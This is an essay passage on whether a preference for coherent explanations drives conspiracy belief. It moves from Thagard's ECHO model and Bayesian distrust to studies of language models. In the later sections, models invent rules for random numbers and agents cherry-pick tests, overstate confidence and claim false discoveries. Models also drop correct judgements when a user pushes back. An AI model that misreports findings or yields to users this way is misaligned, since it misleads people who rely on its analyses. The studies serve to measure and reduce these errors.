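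## Does a taste for coherence lead to conspiracy belief?

Conspiracy theories explain many known facts with one hidden cause, which people seem to like in an explanation. Wojtowicz and DeDeo attribute belief in such theories partly to giving connections too much weight. Their account relies on the assumption that people judge a theory by how well its parts fit together, a kind of judgement that the philosopher Paul Thagard modelled on a computer.

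### How ECHO weighs a set of beliefs

Explanatory coherence is how well a set of beliefs and observations fit together, given which ones explain or contradict one another. *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (Thagard, 1997) sets out seven principles for judging it. A hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains, and hypotheses that explain something together cohere with one another. Hypotheses that explain similar facts in similar ways also cohere. Contradictory claims do not cohere, and neither do rival explanations of the same fact, unless something connects them. For example, scientists treated a meteorite and a falling sea level as rival explanations of the dinosaurs' extinction, although both could have happened. Observations have some credibility of their own, but a person can still reject one that fits badly with everything else.

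Thagard's program, ECHO, turns these principles into a network. Each belief or observation is a node with an activation between −1 (firmly rejected) and 1 (firmly accepted). Two nodes that cohere get a link with a standard weight of 0.04, and two that conflict get a link of −0.06. Every link works in both directions. All the nodes start at 0 except a special evidence node, which stays at 1 and has a positive link to each observation.

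The program then updates all the nodes at once, over and over. A node's input is the sum of its neighbours' activations, each multiplied by the weight of the link. If the input is positive:

new activation = 0.95 × old activation + input × (1 − old activation)

If the input is negative, the last bracket becomes (1 + old activation). The 0.95 makes a node lose a twentieth of its activation each round unless input from its neighbours offsets the loss. Activation spreads from the evidence to the observations and then to the hypotheses that explain them, while rival hypotheses reduce one another's activation. The program stops when the activations settle and accepts the nodes with positive activation.

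### A burst pipe or a plot

Suppose a town's water turns brown on the day the mayor cancels a public meeting. The plain account is that a water main burst under the town hall. The rival account is that a chemical company polluted the water, the mayor takes the company's money, and the police are protecting them both. Its supporters use all three claims together to explain each fact.

In ECHO, the burst pipe has a positive link to each fact. Each of the plot's three claims has positive links to both facts and to the other two claims, and a negative link to the burst pipe. In the first round, the activation of each fact rises to 0.04. In the second, it reaches about 0.076, and the burst pipe rises to 0.0032, which is 2 × 0.04 × 0.04. If the plot's links have full strength, each of its claims also rises to 0.0032. From then on, the three claims raise one another's activation and lower that of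 the burst pipe. The table gives the activations once the network has settled.

| Version of the network | Burst pipe | Each claim in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Plot's positive links at full strength | −0.62 | 0.75 |
| Plot's positive links divided by three | 0.71 | −0.45 |
| Divided by three, with two extra facts that only the plot explains | −0.60 | 0.61 |

In the first row, the plot wins even though it explains nothing that the burst pipe doesn't. Thagard prevents this by dividing the strength of an explanation's links by the number of hypotheses it needs. The second row applies this penalty, so each of the plot's three claims gets only a third as much activation from the facts. The burst pipe becomes more active than these claims early on and suppresses them.

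Suppose a neighbour saw a company van near the pumping station the night before, and the police chief has just bought an expensive car. The burst pipe explains neither fact, and adding them makes the plot win again despite the penalty. The van and the car end up with higher activations (0.56) than the brown water and the cancelled meeting (0.45). This is because links work in both directions, so the rejected burst pipe lowers the activations of the facts it explained.

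ECHO also cannot directly represent that pipes burst often and three-way plots are rare, since both accounts start at 0. A user could add that knowledge as further nodes, such as one for the age of the pipes. Thagard sees the program as an efficient approximation to reasoning with probabilities, useful because people seldom know all the probabilities that an exact calculation would need. Another of his principles makes a hypothesis less acceptable when much of the relevant evidence remains unexplained. This rule would count against an economic theory that explained the stock market crashes of 1929 and 1987 but no others. The rule is sensible, but it also gives people a reason to look for a theory that explains all the evidence.

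Drawing on a visit to a flat-earth conference, Fernbach and Bogard (2023) name explanatory coherence and faulty updating of beliefs as two critical ideas for understanding how conspiracy theorists think (*Conspiracy Theory as Individual and Group Behavior*).

### Facts that the official account leaves out

Philosophers had already noticed that conspiracy theories gain a lot from facts like the van and the car. Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, calls these facts errant data. The official account either doesn't explain them or seems to be contradicted by them. His main example is the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, which killed 168 people. A little over an hour after the explosion, police stopped Timothy McVeigh, who was driving a car without license plates. A jury eventually convicted him of the bombing.

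Conspiracy writers pointed to early news reports that the federal firearms agency had received a warning, and said that none of its staff were in the building. They also asked why a man who had planned such an attack would flee in a car that was sure to attract the police. One popular theory explained all of this by claiming that the agency had been watching a group of bombers, lost track of them, and then framed McVeigh, who had helped build the bomb but did not know it had gone off.

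A theory of this kind will always seem to explain more than the official account, because it covers both the official facts and the stray ones. Keeley regards this unity as the main attraction of conspiracy theories. But he argues that even the best theory should not fit all the data, because some are false. Witnesses misremember, and early news reports are often wrong.

Large events also produce many details that look suspicious by chance. If investigators and reporters record 2,000 details about a bombing, and one in a hundred looks suspicious for no particular reason, somebody will have about 20 to connect. A theory built afterwards to fit those 20 gets no more support from them than Adler's theory got from the difficult child.

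Other philosophers reply that every theory has errant data. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* gives David Coady's and M Dentith's version of this point, with the example that some conspiracy theories about the September 11, 2001 attacks can't explain why Osama bin Laden claimed responsibility on video. A fair comparison therefore includes everything that each theory explains badly, but conspiracy theorists tend to count only the problems with the theory they reject.

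Keeley does not accept the usual complaint that conspiracy theories cannot be refuted. Real conspirators do plant false evidence, and a strict rule against theories that predict false evidence might have ended the Watergate investigation too early. He also says that evidence against a conspiracy can properly count in its favour. Under Bayes' rule, this is true only in special cases. An agency's denial of involvement supports the conspiracy theory only if a guilty agency is more likely to issue one than an innocent agency. If both would certainly deny involvement, the denial does not change the odds.

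### Do believers find these theories broad?

Psychologists studying conspiracy belief have mostly asked who believes and why. *Reasons to believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2025), a review of believers' motives, analyses 971 effect sizes. There is much less research on how people judge the theories as explanations.

Marsh and Kleinberg (2025), in *Go Big or Go Hoax*, tested Keeley's idea on 400 Americans. They wrote short conspiracy accounts of 40 little-known topics, together with factual accounts of similar length. Each participant read 20 accounts of one kind and rated them from 0 to 100. The conspiracy accounts got lower average ratings for how much they explained (32, against 45 for the factual ones) and for how well new discoveries would fit them (35 against 56).

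Most participants did not believe the conspiracy accounts, which scored only 26 for believability. But those who found them more believable also thought they explained more. The correlation was 0.79 for the conspiracy accounts and 0.51 for the factual ones. A broad theory may persuade people, or people who are already persuaded may come to see it as broad. Marsh and Kleinberg's data can't distinguish these possibilities, and people who tend to give high ratings would also produce some correlation.

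Believability also rose almost as much with how well people expected new discoveries to fit the theory. This seems to conflict with the habit of avoiding explanations that make unchecked predictions. But people were not asked what the theory predicted, so a true theory would score well, and so would a loose one that could fit any discovery.

In Mirabile and Horne (2019), *Explanatory Virtues and Belief in Conspiracy Theories*, 301 people first said how strongly they believed four well-known theories, including one that the American government arranged the September 11 attacks. They then read a passage about each theory and rated qualities such as breadth, coherence and simplicity. Stronger believers gave higher ratings, even though they had been told to set their own beliefs aside. Half of the passages argued directly for the conspiracy, and the other half criticized the official account.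 People rated the direct arguments higher on every quality except how expert they sounded, although Mirabile and Horne had expected criticism of the official account to make the theories more appealing. Stray facts may therefore be most persuasive as part of a story that explains them.

### Seeing patterns in noise

If people have a general taste for connections, conspiracy believers might also see patterns where none exist. Psychologists call this illusory pattern perception, and many have thought that it makes up for a feeling of helplessness. *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) supported that idea with six experiments, in which participants who lacked control more often saw images in visual noise, false correlations in stock market information, and conspiracies. In one experiment, people who had recalled a situation they could not control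 were more likely to link a burst of emails with a missed promotion.

Later experiments have mostly failed to find the effect. *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (Van Elk and Lodder, 2018) reports seven experiments on magical thinking, paranormal belief, conspiracy belief and the tendency to detect living agents. None of these showed a reliable change, and the data favoured no effect. Van Elk and Lodder also reanalysed earlier studies and found strong signs that journals had selectively published positive results.

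*Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* (Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt, 2020) reports another six studies. In the first, 272 people wrote about a time when they had no control, a time when they had complete control, or the previous night's dinner. On a seven-point scale of conspiracy thinking, the no-control group averaged 3.66, the complete-control group 3.84 and the dinner group 3.99. These differences could easily have been chance, and they ran in the opposite direction from the theory. Changing the method in the next three studies made no difference. *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?* (Stojanov and Halberstadt, 2020) pooled published and unpublished work and found an average effect of only 0.05 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

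However, van Prooijen and Acker (2015), in *The influence of control on belief in conspiracy theories*, found that people believed less in conspiracy theories after being reminded of the control they had. Stojanov and colleagues object that the questions about the building of a metro line in Amsterdam described ordinary corruption that a reasonable person might suspect. They also found that people who generally felt less in control did believe more, with a correlation of about −0.24 in the first study. Belief could be making people feel powerless, or hardship could be causing both. On present evidence, briefly feeling helpless does not make people conspiracy theorists.

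Even without this cause, pattern perception could still contribute to conspiracy belief. Dieguez, Wagner-Egger and Gauvrit tested this idea in 2015 by asking people how random various strings of symbols were. Believers and non-believers gave similar answers. *Connecting the dots* (2018), by van Prooijen and colleagues, did find a link. People who saw more patterns in random coin tosses also believed more in conspiracies and the supernatural. The same was true of patterns in chaotic paintings, but not in paintings that had a real structure.

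These results may be compatible, because they involve different judgements. A person can accept that a coin produced a sequence by chance and still notice a run of heads that seems to mean something. In another study, van Prooijen and colleagues told some participants to search for patterns. The instructions affected belief only indirectly, through the number of patterns people saw. This is weaker evidence than a direct effect on belief would have been, because people who readily see patterns may also differ in other ways.

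People often judge a story to be more probable than one part of it, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. A story about a corrupt mayor and the police who protect him, for example, can't be more probable than the claim that the mayor is corrupt. Brotherton and French reported in 2014 that people with stronger conspiracy beliefs made this mistake more often. Someone who makes it may feel that each new accomplice makes the story more probable.

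A general tendency to reason carelessly explains only a little of conspiracy belief. *Reflective thinking predicts lower conspiracy beliefs* (Yelbuz, Madan and Alper, 2022) combined 145 samples and found a correlation of −0.19 between reflective thinking and conspiracy belief, which means that reflective thinking accounts for less than 4% of the variation in conspiracy belief between people.

The best experimental evidence that connections matter comes from *Suspicious binds* (2018). In a study of 214 people, those who preferred a conspiracy explanation for an event such as a journalist's death also tended to think that similar recent events had helped to cause it. In another study, of 211 people, the experimenters varied the circumstances and found that conspiracy explanations of a tragedy became more popular when it belonged to a cluster of similar tragedies and, separately, when they led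 people to see a causal connection.

Part of this is good reasoning. Several journalists dying in one month is better evidence of a common cause than a single death, just as seven rising shares were better evidence of manipulation than three. To show that people go too far, an experimenter would need to know how much the cluster ought to move them, and invented tragedies seldom come with the necessary probabilities. (Researchers have also asked language models to rate suspicious coincidences.)

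### Do believers' views fit together?

People who believe one conspiracy theory tend to believe others. Some psychologists concluded that believers hold a closed system in which every theory supports the rest. *Rise of QAnon*, a 2021 conference paper, applies Thagard's account to such systems. It suggests that people may adopt a new belief when it fits the explanatory model they already have.

In 2012, Wood, Douglas and Sutton published a result that is hard to reconcile with this view. People who agreed more that Princess Diana had faked her own death also agreed more that she had been murdered. Likewise, people who agreed more that bin Laden was already dead when American forces reached his compound also agreed more that he was still alive afterwards. ECHO would have a negative link between the two claims in each pair, so a strong taste for coherence should make people choose between them.

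In *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Belief Systems*, Hagen (2018) doubts that the participants believed contradictions, and simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose 100 people rate two contradictory theories from 1 to 7. Eighty reject both and give each a 1. Ten rate the first theory 6 and the second 2, and the other ten do the reverse. The two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.29, although nobody believes both theories. When van Prooijen and colleagues studied the question in 2023, they found that people who rejected both theories produced most of the correlation.

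A person can take both theories seriously without being confused. Someone who becomes sure that officials are lying, but does not know what they are hiding, could raise the probability of murder to 40% and of a faked death to 20%. This fits another of the 2012 findings, which Poth and Dolega describe in *Believing Conspiracy Theories*. The contradictory theories correlated more strongly with the general belief in a cover-up than with each other, and the link between them disappeared once the researchers controlled for that belief.

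In 2022, Miani, Hills and Bangerter compared conspiracy texts with ordinary texts about the same events, using a collection of 88 million words. Each conspiracy text tended to cover more varied topics and was less cohesive. But the conspiracy texts resembled one another more than the ordinary texts did, and their topics were more interconnected. Several might link vaccines to banks, for example. If believers have a taste for coherence, it seems to concern how events connect to a hidden enemy more than whether a particular argument is coherent.

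### Protecting a belief by distrusting the evidence

If a general belief in cover-ups holds these theories together, distrust might explain conspiracy belief without a special taste for coherence. Poth and Dolega argue that a believer who resists contrary evidence may be following Bayes' rule correctly. They start from the fact that nobody can test a theory without relying on other assumptions. A laboratory report that the town's water is clean counts against the pollution theory only if the laboratory is honest. The believer can give up either the theory or the assumption that the laboratory is honest, which philosophers call an auxiliary assumption.

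Let *h* be the theory that the company polluted the water, *a* the assumption that the laboratory is honest, and *e* the clean report. In the simplest case, the report rules out only the combination of *h* and *a*. Removing that combination and rescaling the rest gives:

P(*h* | *e*) = P(*h*) × (1 − P(*a* | *h*)) ÷ (1 − P(*h*) × P(*a* | *h*))

P(*a* | *h*) is the probability that the laboratory would be honest if the theory were true. Both numbers on the right make a large difference.

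| Belief in the theory beforehand | Belief after the report, if trust in the laboratory is 0.3 | Belief after the report, if trust is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The report lowers belief in every case, but someone whose belief falls from 0.9 to 0.86 will seem to an observer to have ignored it.

More reports should eventually settle the matter if the believer judges each laboratory separately. With trust of 0.3 in each, every clean report multiplies the odds of the theory by 0.7, and after seven reports the theory is less likely than not. But the believer may instead make an auxiliary assumption about laboratories in general. Then, if the theory is true, the first clean report shows that laboratories lie about the water, and later clean reports from other laboratories provide no further evidence against the theory. Belief stays at 0.86 however many laboratories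 test the water. A general suspicion of laboratories therefore protects the theory better than separate suspicions of each one, and it also sounds simpler.

Keeley thinks this is where conspiracy theories go wrong. When the police, the press and rival agencies all fail to expose the plot, believers have to assume that these groups are part of it, and end up distrusting nearly every source of information. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* reports Steve Clarke's reply that a believer can usually limit the suspicion to particular people and issues. Clarke seems right about Watergate, which involved one administration, but a claim that every laboratory in the world is lying requires much wider distrust.

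Astronomers also blamed an auxiliary assumption when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, and they were right. Poth and Dolega conclude that the fault in conspiracy belief, if any, lies in how the theory develops over time. Repairs to a good theory lead to discoveries, as they did in the searches for Neptune and for Nixon's Watergate tapes, while a bad theory keeps needing repairs and never settles into a stable, well-confirmed set of beliefs. Their account shows that a reasonable person could think this way, but not that believers actually do. It also leaves open where the high prior and the low trust came from. A person could have acquired both by giving too much weight to connections.

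Surveys give some support to distrust as an explanation for conspiracy belief. In CREST's *Meta-Analysis of Psychological, Cognitive and Personality Correlates*, the strongest predictor of conspiracy belief was feeling discriminated against. Feeling threatened and feeling that society has lost its rules were moderate predictors, and the need for control was a weak one. People who have been treated unfairly may have good reason to distrust officials, but discrimination is not the same as distrust, and these correlations don't show what caused the belief.

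The experiments on clusters of tragedies suggest that seeing connections makes people readier to suspect a plot. Distrust then probably stops official evidence from correcting them. Distrust looks more important for keeping such beliefs, though no study here has measured the two together. A language model might therefore produce a grand theory without any particular bias toward such theories. If a user insists that the laboratories, the police and the newspapers are all lying, a model that accepts this and reasons carefully from it could still conclude that the company poisoned the water.

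## Do language models find patterns in random data?

Researchers have tested whether models see connections even when nothing the user says encourages them to, using random numbers, evenly matched lists of good and bad deeds, and records of drugs that make no difference. The models often reported a pattern, but the results depended heavily on how the question was worded. In one of the tests, a careful reasoner could give the answer that the researchers counted as an illusion.

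### Rules for random numbers

In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) showed five models the first five terms of 724 number series and asked them to explain the regularity in one sentence. (The title comes from Francis Bacon, who thought the human mind tends to suppose more order in the world than it finds.) Some series followed a simple rule, such as adding 8 each time. Others followed such a rule except for one term, which was off by 1. A hundred series were random numbers between 1 and 99. OpenAI's o3, one of the five models, judged all the answers. It accepted any rule that did not contradict the five numbers and, for series without an exact rule, it also accepted the answer that the series was random.

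Every model was right about every arithmetic series, but on the random series only 26.8% of answers were acceptable. For the series 54, 74, 24, 5, 23, the model o3 answered that each term comes from reversing the digits of the previous one, then alternately adding and subtracting 29. This works for the first step, since 45 + 29 = 74, but fails at the second, because 47 − 29 is 18, not 24.

One objection is that requesting "the regularity" in the prompt implied that there was one. Ishikawa and colleagues therefore tried a second prompt, in which they told the models they could call a series random if they found no significant regularity. The share of acceptable answers rose to 78.0%.

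| Answers about random series, average of five models | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The series is random | 12.8% | 75.8% |
| A rule that fits all five numbers | 14.0% | 2.2% |
| A rule that does not fit | 73.2% | 22.0% |

(The judge could also grade "random" as a correct account of how the series arose, so the middle row may include a few such answers.)

Most of the false rules disappeared once the prompt allowed another answer. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which still gave a false rule for 70 of the 100 random series, while the other four models averaged 10. So most of these models could recognise randomness but did not report it unprompted. That is still a problem in practice because people often ask leading questions, such as when a shopkeeper asks why sales fell on Tuesday and assumes there was a reason.

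Another objection is that any five numbers fit some formula, just as a polynomial could pass through all seven of Galileo's measurements. For 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3 noticed that the first, third and fifth numbers fall by 27 each time, while the second and fourth rise by 24. The rule fits, and the judge accepted it, but it is a coincidence that required only the fifth number to take one particular value, which had about a 1 in 99 chance. A model that tries enough unrelated rules will often find one that fits by chance, as players could in the banana game. The measure of success therefore gives models too much credit for finding coincidences. But the objection doesn't apply to the 73% of answers that contradicted numbers in the prompt.

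Using a model as the judge seems to have had little effect on the results. When the researchers graded 21 explanations themselves, o3 gave the same grade to 17 of them. It disagreed only once about whether an answer was acceptable, when it rejected a rule that fit. As judge, o3 accepted 52 of its own 100 answers about random series, and 28 of those 52 said that the series was random. Ishikawa and colleagues suggest that o3 either could not check its rules properly or asserted rules that it recognised as wrong. Judging was easier than answering, though, because the prompt told o3 how each series had arisen and gave it one rule to check. The result shows that o3 often failed to make a check it was capable of, but not that it knowingly gave false answers.

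The series with one wrong term bear more directly on overgeneralization. On arithmetic series of this kind, the second prompt raised the share of acceptable answers only from 41.7% to 53.8%. All of that rise came from answers that the series was random, which went from none to 13.1%, while the share that gave an acceptable rule fell slightly, to 40.7%. Given 1, 9, 17, 25, 32, o3 said that each term is 8 more than the one before, although the last is only 7 more. A person might reasonably treat the 32 as a misprint but should say so, as Gemini did when the last of five powers of −5 was one too large. Models that ignored the wrong term behaved much like the people who kept applying the climate rule to vehicles that broke it.

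### More good deeds or a better record

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people on three tasks adapted from psychology. The researchers recruited 100 people for each task and ran each model 100 times.

In the first task, participants read 39 statements about animals from two groups and chose which group a new teammate should come from. The larger group had 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 good and 4 bad, so the proportions were the same. In the second task, they chose between two companies, one with 16 positive and 8 negative reports and the other with 8 positive and 4 negative. In the third, they judged how likely it was that two events were connected.

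| Result | People | Average of nine models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the smaller group | 46% | 15% | 12% |
| Chose the smaller company | 40% | 31% | 43% |
| Mean rating of a connection, from 1 to 7 | 4.34 | 5.37 | 6.24 |

For the first two tasks, Mai and colleagues treat 50% as the neutral answer and anything significantly lower as a sign that the model has linked the larger group with goodness. Probability theory doesn't support that standard. Suppose someone starts with a uniform prior, which treats every possible proportion of good acts as equally likely. The probability that a group's next act will be good is then:

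(good acts seen + 1) ÷ (all acts seen + 2)

This gives 19/28, or 0.679, for the larger group and 10/15, or 0.667, for the smaller one. The prior moves both estimates from the observed 0.692 towards one half, and it moves the smaller group's estimate further because that group has less evidence. The difference is tiny, but the chooser has no other reason to prefer either group, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would choose the larger group every time and would appear, on this test, to have the strongest possible illusion.

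The right choice also depends on the prior. Someone who expected animals to behave well 80% of the time would raise their estimates for both groups, again more for the smaller one, and so should choose the smaller group. Only someone who expected a proportion of exactly 9 in 13, or who ignored the amount of evidence, would have no preference.

Mai and colleagues also ran a control in which the larger group had the worse record, with 16 good acts out of 24 compared with 9 out of 13 for the smaller group. Four models still chose the smaller group only 22% to 35% of the time. Whether this was a mistake again depends on the prior. A uniform prior is equivalent to having already seen one good act and one bad one. The last column of the table uses a stronger prior centred on one half, equivalent to having seen five of each.

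| Record | Estimate with a uniform prior | Estimate with the stronger prior |
|---|---|---|
| 18 good, 8 bad (larger group, main test) | 0.679 | 0.639 |
| 9 good, 4 bad (smaller group, both tests) | 0.667 | 0.609 |
| 16 good, 8 bad (larger group, control) | 0.654 | 0.618 |

With a uniform prior, the smaller group is the better choice in the control, so the defence that worked for the main test fails here. With the stronger prior, the larger group is better in both tests. In the control, the larger group becomes the better choice once the prior exceeds 8/3 (about 2.7) imagined acts of each kind. In the matching control for companies (14 positive reports and 8 negative against 8 and 4), the threshold is 4. Neither threshold is unreasonable for someone who expects most groups to be middling, so the control does not prove that the models made an error.

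A simpler explanation is that the models favoured whichever group had more good acts. Many of their written reasons cited an overall impression or said that one group had more positive examples. In another control, both groups had 13 acts, and the models usually preferred the group with 9 good acts to the one with 7. Mai and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models can use proportions when the amounts of evidence are equal, but counting good acts would produce the same choice. A tester could separate the two explanations by swapping the numbers of good and bad acts, so that the larger group has 8 good acts and 18 bad ones and the smaller has 4 good and 9 bad. A reasoner with a prior centred on one half should then choose the smaller group, while a model that counts good acts would still choose the larger.

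The comparison with people is also hard to interpret. Someone who lost interest in the 39 statements and picked a group at random would choose the smaller one half the time. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check, but a result of 46% could still come from careful weighing, indifference or boredom.

### The emails before a lost promotion

The third task used two scenarios. In one, an employee notices a burst of emails between the boss and a coworker the day before losing a promotion. In the other, the families of three construction company owners stay at the same bed and breakfast, and all three companies then raise their prices. Participants rated the connection on a scale where 4 meant "uncertain" and 6 meant "very likely".

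Again, 4 isn't necessarily the correct answer. Suppose there was a 1 in 10 chance that the coworker influenced the decision, and a burst of emails was ten times as likely if they did than if they didn't. The odds that the coworker influenced it are then 10 to 9, just above even. If the burst was only twice as likely, the odds are 2 to 9. The story doesn't include any of these numbers, and readers may also assume that a detail would not be in the story unless it mattered.

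In control stories where the promotion decision came before the emails, or the price decisions before the visits, four models' average ratings fell to about 2.6. When records proved a connection, the averages were between 6.6 and 7.0. The models therefore responded to evidence, but GPT-5.2 rated the ambiguous stories at 6.24, much closer to its rating for proof than to "uncertain". It averaged 6.17 when the researchers added eight more scenarios, including a lost scholarship and a failed restaurant inspection. A few emails are weak grounds for "very likely", so these ratings are better evidence of a bias than the choices between groups. A small model based on DeepSeek-R1 did not share the bias. It averaged 4.14, slightly below the people's average.

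Asking models to think step by step reduced these differences, but the models still chose the smaller group 20 percentage points less often than people did, and the smaller company 6 points less often. They also still rated the suspicious coincidences 11% higher.

### Reminders and changes inside the network

Mai and colleagues then tried two ways to reduce the effect in three small open models. They first added a reminder to the prompt. For the group task, they told the model to work out each group's proportion of good acts and ignore the totals, and they gave a worked example. For the coincidences, they told the model to list other explanations, weigh the evidence on both sides and admit uncertainty.

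The second method changed the model's internal activity. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks this activity into many features that people can try to label. They found the ten features that changed most when the reminder was present. Then they removed the reminder and added those changes to the model's activity while it wrote its answer.

| Model | Smaller group chosen: original, reminder, adjustment | Mean rating of coincidences: original, reminder, adjustment |
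|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 17%, 25%, 35% | 5.94, 4.90, 4.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama-8B | 28%, 50%, 57% | 4.14, 3.44, 3.80 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11%, 24%, 32% | 5.12, 3.80, 4.04 |

Both methods moved the answers in the intended direction, but this does not show that the models reasoned better. The group reminder more or less tells the model to give the neutral answer, and it describes the totals as irrelevant, which is wrong for anyone with a uniform prior. For the coincidences, a tester would also need to check whether ratings stay high when the reminder is given with strong evidence. A model that lowered every rating by a point would do well in this table without being any better at telling a plot from a coincidence.

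The adjustment was also less precise than it might appear. In Llama-8B, changing ten randomly chosen features raised the choice of the smaller group to 29%, two thirds of the improvement from changing the selected ten. It also lowered the coincidence rating to 5.31, more than two fifths of the reduction from the selected ten. If the selected features controlled the illusion, pushing them the opposite way should have strengthened it, but the results were almost unchanged. Stronger adjustments damaged the output, and at five times the chosen strength, 37 of 100 answers to the group task were invalid. For ordinary users, an easier remedy is to let the model answer "random" or "uncertain", which worked well on the number series for four of the five models.

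### Drugs that make no difference

Illusory causation is psychologists' term for seeing a cause where the data show no relation. In the standard test, people read about patients who did or did not take a drug, and the same proportion recovers either way. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave 1,000 such cases to three models that are now old. Each case listed between 20 and 100 patients, and the models rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The average rating was 75.7 for GPT-4o-mini, 40.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

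A careful reasoner might answer slightly above 0. Suppose 10 of 20 patients recover with a drug and 10 of 20 recover without it. The best estimate of the benefit is zero, but with so few patients the true figure could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower. Because the scale has no negative ratings, someone who counted every harmful possibility as 0 and averaged over all the possibilities would give a rating of about 6. That might explain a slightly positive answer, but not the models' average of 76. Knowing that some drugs work doesn't explain it either, because the models rated treatments with invented names at least as highly as real ones.

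The wording of the question could account for more of the result. The models had to rate "to what extent" the drug was effective, replying only with a number, on a scale that labelled 50 as "quite effective". Claude's median rating was 50, which may reflect a habit of choosing the middle of a scale. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme ratings, and their study had no human comparison group.

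The review *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) argues that people who make this mistake are not necessarily irrational. When patients recover without the drug, people may suppose that something else caused those recoveries, and so keep believing that the drug works. That other cause, like the astronomers' unseen planet, needs to be checked independently.

Models can look far more sceptical when the task is to evaluate a claim. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,147 short cases, some with sound causal claims and others with traps, such as mistaking the order of events for cause and effect. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) used 454 of these cases and found that leading models rejected nearly all the unjustified claims of association, but Claude 3.5 Haiku also rejected 60% of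 the justified ones. When asked what would have happened in other circumstances, GPT-5.2 said 92% of the time that the answer depended on missing information. Even leading models often abandoned a correct rejection when a user disagreed. A model that is too credulous when asked how well a drug works may therefore be too doubtful when asked whether a study proves that it works.

### Newer models looking for a signal

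None of the number-series or group-choice results comes from the leading models of late 2026. The closest thing to a retest is *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026), which gave four AI agents 700 months of simulated share returns and eight other series that might predict them. The agents could write and run their own code. Each had to build a forecasting model and say whether it would beat the historical average. In 110 of the simulated samples, nothing predicted the returns.

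The agents nevertheless claimed success in 16% to 44% of these samples, while a standard statistical test, corrected for the number of predictors tried, gave a positive result in 8%. The correction matters because at least one useless predictor passed the usual 5% threshold by chance in 51% of the 80 samples that Liu checked for this. Accepting every such result would have led to more false claims than the agents made.

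Liu then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agents to claim success only if they could reject chance at the 5% level after accounting for everything they had tried. The table gives results for three of the agents. Liu had also rerun the last two without the rule.

| Agent | False claims in random data: without and with the rule | Real but weak predictors detected: without and with the rule |
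|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34%, 3% | 74%, 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20%, 0% | 59%, 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41%, 1% | 71%, 15% |

The rule almost eliminated false claims, but Sol and Terra then also missed most of the real predictors. Without the rule, these three agents were about as good at telling signal from noise as a standard test set to produce the same number of false claims. They lacked a strict enough threshold, and the original instructions had not set one. The fourth agent, Qwen3-32B, could barely tell signal from noise, claiming success almost as often without a predictor (40%) as with one (44%).

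A low threshold can be sensible if missing a discovery is worse than a false alarm, but that doesn't justify overconfidence. When Opus claimed success, it gave its forecast an average 59% chance of beating the historical average, but only 41% of those forecasts did. The figures for Terra were 66% and 35%. The agents also claimed success more often when told that earlier research had found a real signal. In a separate set of samples, some with a signal and some without, Opus claimed success in 61% of cases after this hint and in 32% after a discouraging one. Some change is reasonable because earlier research is evidence, but users who hope for a discovery may easily give the same hint.

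Models also report fewer false effects when they must choose their analysis before seeing the results. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) tested eleven models on experiments in which the treatment had no effect. Models that tried ten rounds of analysis on the same data reported a significant effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, about twice the expected 5%. When they had to choose each analysis before the next batch of data arrived, the rate was 5.4% to 7.9%.

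In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) shuffled each column of real datasets, which destroyed any relation between the columns, and asked GPT-5.2-Codex the original research questions. It sometimes answered with a strong yes. In some of these cases it had misunderstood statistical significance, and in others it had tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one. Asking another agent for a confidence estimate helped little. On the shuffled data, its estimates of how often a repeat of the analysis would give a more positive answer had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true rate.

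### One false pattern or one grand theory

These mistakes are mostly limited to a single case, such as a false rule for five numbers or a false belief about one drug. A model could make all of them without preferring a single theory that explains many things. In the number-series test, o3 and o4-mini used atomic numbers, football players, tarot and telephone country codes to explain different series, which looks more like many strange little theories than one theory applied everywhere.

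The suspicious coincidences come closer, because a secret agreement between three companies would explain both the visits and the prices. But participants rated only that connection and did not choose between it and several separate causes. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) provides slight evidence about such a choice. It tested six models on 1,360 of the CausalT5k cases, and every model failed on six of them. In four of those six, all about history, the models accepted a single cause that was real but incomplete, such as printing money as the cause of Germany's hyperinflation in the 1920s. Four cases are far too few to establish a general preference, especially since the researchers selected them because every model had failed.

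A proper test would give a model several facts, tell it how common each possible cause is, and offer both a shared cause and separate ones, as Lombrozo did with the alien's diseases. The rising shares would also work as a test. A model that only finds false patterns might invent a different reason for each company's rise, while one that overvalues connections would attribute every rise to the same secret group before the evidence justified it.

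## Do language models overstate what evidence shows?

A language model can mislead people without inventing a pattern itself, by stating a real finding too broadly or by agreeing with a user who has invented a pattern. A preference for broad theories could cause these errors, but so could loose wording or training that rewards pleasing answers.

### Summaries that lose their limits

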